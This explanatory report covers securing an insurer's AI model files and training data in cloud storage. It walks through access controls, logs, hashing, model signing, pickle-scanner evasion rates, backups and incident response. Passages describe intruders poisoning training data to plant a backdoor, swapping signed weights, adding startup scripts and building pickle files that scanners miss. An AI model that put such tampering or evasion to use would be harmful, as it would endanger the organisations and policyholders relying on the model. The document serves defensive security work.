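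A scanner can miss credentials with no recognisable format, such as an ordinary password, and raises false alarms. Blocking every suspicious upload would frustrate developers, but staff who see many false alarms may dismiss a real alert. When the scanner finds a working key, the owner has to cancel it.

Logs of each read and write help the insurer notice a theft and find out which files the thief took, though they can't prevent one. They are most useful when each job has its own identity. For example, if the serving identity normally reads the weights from three known machines, a download from a fourth should trigger an alert. The insurer should store the logs where none of the recorded identities can delete them.

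Microsoft also sells a monitoring service, Defender for Storage, which doesn't need these logs. Its alerts include warnings about unusually large downloads and suspicious use of signed links. Microsoft warns that intruders may turn off logging or copy files slowly enough to avoid an alert. They may also copy files to their own Azure account over Microsoft's internal network. The insurer should therefore also set an alert for any change to the logging or network settings.

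### How the controls would have worked in earlier incidents

The table applies these controls to real incidents and researchers' tests. It assumes that the owner had set up each control correctly.

| Incident or test | Would have prevented it | Would have limited it | Would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 30-year link | Switching off account keys | A short, narrow link | Blocking anonymous access |
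| 302.ai's open container | Blocking anonymous access | Alerts on large downloads | Switching off account keys |
| Sysdig's eight-minute intrusion | Blocking anonymous access, or using a role instead of a key | Fewer rights for the key and the function | Logs that staff check once a day |
| Orca's changed script | Letting only the code-release identity write scripts | Fewer rights for the machine, no single sign-on | Switching off account keys |
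| NetSPI's edited notebook, using a key | Switching off account keys | Fewer rights for the machine's identity | Blocking anonymous access |
| Google's upload flaw | Choosing the bucket and checking its owner | Possibly fewer rights for the serving identity | Every control on the customer's own buckets |
| Storm-0501's mass deletion | A second factor on the administrator's account | Alerts on changed settings | Any setting an Owner can reverse |

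Secret scanning would be hard to place in the first row, because Microsoft's scanner detected the link but the company dismissed the finding. A short-lived link would have been impractical for models that Microsoft wanted to publish permanently.

Blocking anonymous access and removing long-lived keys would have prevented four of the seven cases. The insurer can check both settings across its whole organisation, so they are a good place to start. But in Orca's test, the user had been given permission to write files, so stopping the attack required deciding who should be able to change code.

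### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025, the NSA and other security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which recommends ten practices for protecting the data used in AI systems. These include sorting data by sensitivity, restricting access accordingly, encrypting the data and regularly reassessing the risks. Several others concern where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it.

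The agencies also advise treating an AI system's input and output as equally sensitive. For the insurer, user logs containing answers about a customer's claim therefore need the same protection as the original letters. The agencies also recommend zero trust, in which a system checks each request instead of trusting everything on the company's network. But none of the ten practices specifically covers long-lived storage keys or signed links, so a company could follow the list and still leave an old account key in place.

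Newer American standards are still drafts. NIST, the US standards agency, published a preliminary version of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. Under the draft, organisations would give AI systems their own identities and credentials, according to Inside Privacy, which supports separating training from serving. NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, also mentions work on adapting NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

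A separate NIST draft, SP 800-239, covers access and data storage in AI data centres. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that the draft divides responsibility between the data centre's operator, its customers and the owners of the models, but concentrates on the operator, so it will probably matter less to the insurer than to its cloud provider. NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026. The advice is voluntary for private companies, though government contracts often incorporate NIST publications.

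### Whether safer defaults have reduced exposure

Microsoft's *Azure Baseline Security Mode* (2026) describes seven controls for Azure that the company released in preview in November 2026. The storage controls include blocking anonymous access and refusing account keys. Administrators can first see which accounts don't comply, then enforce the controls in one part of the organisation at a time and grant temporary exceptions. Customers have to opt in, so the defaults stay the same for everyone else. Microsoft gives no figures on how much the controls reduce exposure.

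In Google's incident figures, the share of intrusions that began with weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2% during 2025, but the rise in intrusions through software flaws could explain this fall by itself. Suppose there were 100 intrusions in the first half of the year, and the second half had 75 more through software flaws and no other change. The share that began with weak or missing credentials would drop to 26.9%, even though the number of such intrusions stayed the same.

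Counts of open buckets don't settle the question either. Mysterium VPN found about three times as many as Cable and colleagues had before Amazon changed its default. But the two searches covered different providers and located buckets in different ways, so the higher count doesn't show that the defaults failed. A fair test would repeat one search and compare buckets created before and after the change.

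Any effect on the total is likely to be slow, because these changes mostly apply to new accounts and buckets, and old keys can keep working for years.

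## Checking files before use and recovering after a leak

An intruder who gets past the access controls may replace a model with an altered version that has the same name and size. The insurer can still detect the change before a serving machine loads the file, and can repair much of the damage if it has kept clean copies where the intruder couldn't reach them.

### Fingerprints of files

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, often called a fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, reads the file block by block and mixes each block into a 256-bit result. Changing any part of the file gives a completely different result. For example, the fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" starts with `d7a8fbb3`, but if a full stop is added at the end, it starts with `ef537f25`.

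The insurer's staging program can record the fingerprint of each model it approves. A serving machine then downloads the weights, computes the fingerprint of its copy, and loads the model only if the two fingerprints match. This check detects a change to a single parameter as reliably as it detects a replacement of the whole model. At 1 gigabyte per second, checking a 140-gigabyte model takes 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

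The recorded fingerprint has to be somewhere the storage credential doesn't give access to. If it is in the same bucket as the model, an intruder with write access can replace both. The insurer could keep it in a separate storage account that only the staging program can write to. The program that compares the fingerprints needs the same protection, because an intruder who can edit it can remove the check.

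The machine should also check the copy it is about to load rather than the one in the bucket. In Unit 42's test of the Google upload flaw, the attacker's program replaced the model 1.4 seconds after the upload, so a check before then would have missed the change.

A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the one the insurer approved. It doesn't prove that the approved file was safe.

### Signed lists of files

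An outside customer can't look up the insurer's private record but can check the model's digital signature. Unlike Azure's account-key signatures, a model signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to check, so anyone can verify it but only the private key's holder can produce it.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signer lists all the model's files with their fingerprints, then signs the list. The list can include the weights, the settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and datasets. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

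The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends this format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises developers to sign a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before publication. Anyone who later fine-tunes or converts the model should sign the new version. Users first have to decide whose signatures they trust. They should then check the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it.

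A private signing key can leak like any other key, and a thief could then sign malicious models. To reduce this risk, the specification also supports Sigstore, a free service that gives a signer a short-lived certificate after they log in.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The website marks them with a badge, but users have to run a verification tool to check the copy they downloaded. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature wouldn't reveal earlier tampering.

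Google has tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. The prototype signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity, and recorded the signing in a public log. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the sites that have integrated the specification, but describes this work as an experiment.

Even a signed model may reach users in an unsigned form. Many people run a quantised copy, in which someone has rounded the weights to save space. Its fingerprint differs from the original's, so the original signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of such copies. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the rounding and compare the results.

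Liu and Tsai showed that some of the copies could be checked. They supplied the missing settings for four of the repositories and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Still, a company that wants a smaller model would do better to download the signed original and round its weights itself.

### A model changed after signing

Suppose the insurer's staging program signs version 3 of the assistant on Monday. On Wednesday, an intruder uses a leaked link to replace the weights and add a script that the serving software would run. A new serving machine starts on Thursday, confirms that the signature on the list is valid, and then computes a fingerprint for each file. The values in the table are invented.

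| File | Fingerprint in the signed list | Fingerprint on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| `weights.safetensors` | `7c1e…` | `b940…` |
| `config.json` | `22ad…` | `22ad…` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `e05f…` | `e05f…` |
| `startup.py` | Not listed | `91c3…` |

The weights don't match, so the machine blocks the model from loading and alerts staff. It should also reject the script because it isn't on the list. Otherwise, an intruder could add a new file without changing any of the original ones.

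The intruder can edit the list but can't sign the edited list. Deleting the signature doesn't help if the machine refuses unsigned models. But the intruder could put back an older version of the model with its genuine signature, perhaps one with a known weakness, so the machine also needs to know which version to expect.

For models that never leave the company, a protected record of fingerprints works almost as well as a signature and is simpler to set up. Signatures are more useful to companies that give their models to others.

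### Data poisoned before signing

Suppose the intruder got in three weeks earlier and changed 90 of the 5,000 examples in the cleaned dataset. The insurer trains a model on the dataset, and the model has a backdoor. It passes its tests because none of them includes the trigger. The staging program signs it, and the check succeeds on every serving machine because each one has exactly the model that the insurer approved.

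CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, as an example of a leaked signing key. It is a better example of how signed software can still be malicious, because the intruders added their code to the company's software before the company signed it.

The insurer can narrow the gap by recording the dataset's fingerprint when staff finish cleaning it and having the training program check the fingerprint. This would catch the 90 changed examples, but not false letters that were already in the raw data.

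The insurer should also record which dataset, scripts and starting model went into each version, so that staff will know which models to withdraw if they find the poison later. Public models often lack such a record. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets.

### Formats that can't run code

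A safetensors file holds only tables of numbers and a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes them. Unlike a pickle file, it contains no instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on the company's site and mentions plans to support it within PyTorch.

An outside audit found no critical flaw that would let a safetensors file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The auditors found that the software accepted some files that were also valid in another format, and the developers fixed this. EleutherAI helped commission the audit and acknowledges that no audit can prove software has no flaws.

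Formats that describe a whole model are harder to make safe, even if they look like plain data. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined loading methods whose developers promoted them as secure, and found six previously unknown flaws that let a malicious model run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine-learning library. Keras stores a model's structure as text and has to build working parts from it, which leaves more room for mistakes than reading a table of numbers.

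### How much pickle scanners miss

A scanner checks a pickle file for dangerous instructions before anyone loads it. Two studies from 2026 tested several scanners and got very different results. Qin and colleagues mostly used known attacks, while Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, built new malicious models to evade scanners.

| Tool | Missed by Qin's test | False alarms in Qin's test | Missed in Pradhan's test | False alarms in Pradhan's test |
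|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% | 100% | 0% |
| PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0% | 94.5% |
| DITTO | 0% | 0.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelTracer | Not tested | Not tested | 10.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | Not tested | Not tested | 32.0% | 1.8% |

Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, and Pradhan and colleagues used 3,000 of each. The two teams probably found such different false-alarm rates for PickleScan because they chose different harmless models and may have counted its milder warnings differently.

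ModelScan and PickleScan missed all 3,000 of the new malicious models, but each caught 84 of the 85 that other researchers had collected from Hugging Face. This makes them useful against familiar attacks but poor against a skilled attacker. Fickling caught all the new models only because it flags nearly everything. PyTorch's restricted loading, a setting rather than a scanner, blocked all models of two of the three new types but let through 961 of the 1,000 models of the third.

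The miss rates from Qin and colleagues exclude files a scanner couldn't read. ModelScan missed seven of the 92 malicious models and couldn't read about nine others, so a company that allowed unread files would have let in about 16.

Qin and colleagues' DITTO uses an AI model to judge what a file would do, without running it. In a test they put together themselves, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly harmless demonstrations, when it used GPT-4.1-nano, and made no mistakes when it used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The test didn't include the new models from Pradhan and colleagues.

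The insurer can save its final weights as safetensors and configure the serving machines to reject pickle files. It would then need a scanner only for outside models, which it should open on an isolated machine that cannot access the insurer's storage.

### Keeping clean copies

Fingerprints and scanners can detect a bad file but can't restore the good one. Azure offers several ways to keep earlier copies. Versioning saves the old version whenever someone overwrites or deletes a file, and keeps it until someone explicitly deletes that version. Soft delete keeps deleted files for a set number of days.

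Write-once storage blocks changes and deletion until a set date. Under Microsoft's system, an administrator can shorten or remove an unlocked policy, but nobody can do so once it is locked. Microsoft notes that an unlocked policy also doesn't stop someone from deleting the whole storage account, and it recommends locking a policy soon, typically within 24 hours. Microsoft customers can turn on write-once protection for individual versions across a whole account only when they create the account.

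Each measure protects against some stolen rights but not others:

| Measure | Withstands | Fails against |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Someone who can only write files | An account key, or a role that can delete old versions |
| Soft delete | Someone who can only delete files | Someone who turns it off first, which an account key allows, or damage that staff notice too late |
| Unlocked write-once policy | Someone who can write and delete files | Anyone who can remove the policy |
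| Locked write-once policy | An account key, and even an Owner | Possibly a change of encryption key |
| Backup under separate administrators | Any credential limited to the original account | An identity with rights in both places |

The last weakness of a locked policy comes from how Azure encrypts files. Datadog Security Labs explains that someone who manages a storage account can make its encryption depend on a key they control, then delete that key. Deleting the key makes every file unreadable without altering them, so a write-once policy would presumably not prevent it. Azure normally keeps deleted keys for a while, but that doesn't help the victim if the key is in the attacker's own Azure account. Datadog knows of no public reports of this attack.

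A separate backup is therefore the most dependable of these measures, as long as its administrators use different accounts. It should include several dated copies, since a backup made after an attack contains the altered files.

Write-once storage also prevents the insurer from deleting a file early, even if the insurer no longer needs it or a policyholder has a legal right to have their data erased. Write-once storage therefore suits approved weights and lists of fingerprints better than raw call transcripts.

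### Responding to a leaked key

If someone tells the insurer that one of its account keys is in a public notebook, the insurer should first replace that key. Some programs will fail for a while because there is no time to move them all to the second key beforehand. The insurer should also replace the second key unless it is sure that only one leaked.

Replacing a key also cancels every link signed with it, including any the intruder made, so contractors and customers will need new ones. Microsoft warns that user delegation links keep working, so the insurer has to revoke any suspicious ones separately. The insurer should also look for new users and roles, since the intruder in the Sysdig case created an administrator within minutes.

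Next, staff read the logs from the day the key became public. They list which files strangers read, changed or deleted, and check whether anyone removed a lock or write-once policy. If logging was off, the insurer should assume the intruder copied everything the key could open.

Staff then compare the stored files, including scripts and datasets as well as weights, with the trusted fingerprints. Meanwhile, a colleague should replace any passwords and keys that were in the files, starting with those that give the most access. This can't wait, because an intruder may try a stolen password within minutes.

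What the insurer does next depends on what has changed:

| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| Only the weights differ | Restore the approved weights |
| A script or pickle file differs | Restore it, rebuild every machine that ran it, and check everything those machines could change |
| Training data differs | Restore the data, then resume from a checkpoint saved before the first change or train again |
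| Retrieval documents differ | Restore them and rebuild the search index |
| No trusted fingerprint exists | Compare with a backup from before the leak, or recreate the file from its source |

If an intruder poisoned the data before the insurer trained the old weights, restoring those weights isn't enough. Staff need to find the earliest change to the data and withdraw every model trained after it. If they can't date that change, they should go back to the last snapshot they trust and retrain, even if they have to pay for another long training run.

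Before the assistant goes back into service, the insurer should repeat the tests it used to approve the original model and then record new fingerprints. The tests can show that the repair hasn't broken anything, but they could miss a backdoor, so having a trustworthy snapshot matters more than scoring well on them.

### What the insurer can't undo

The insurer can't get back copied weights or data, and whoever has the weights can keep using them whatever the insurer does to its own storage. Training a new model doesn't change that, though it may make attacks prepared on the old weights less effective.

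If personal data has leaked, the insurer can only warn the people affected and help them guard against fraud. EU and UK law normally require a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so the insurer may have to report before it has finished reading the logs.

It also can't take back answers an altered assistant has already given. If the user logs are intact, staff can find the policyholders who received a false deadline and give them the right one, but some may already have missed it.
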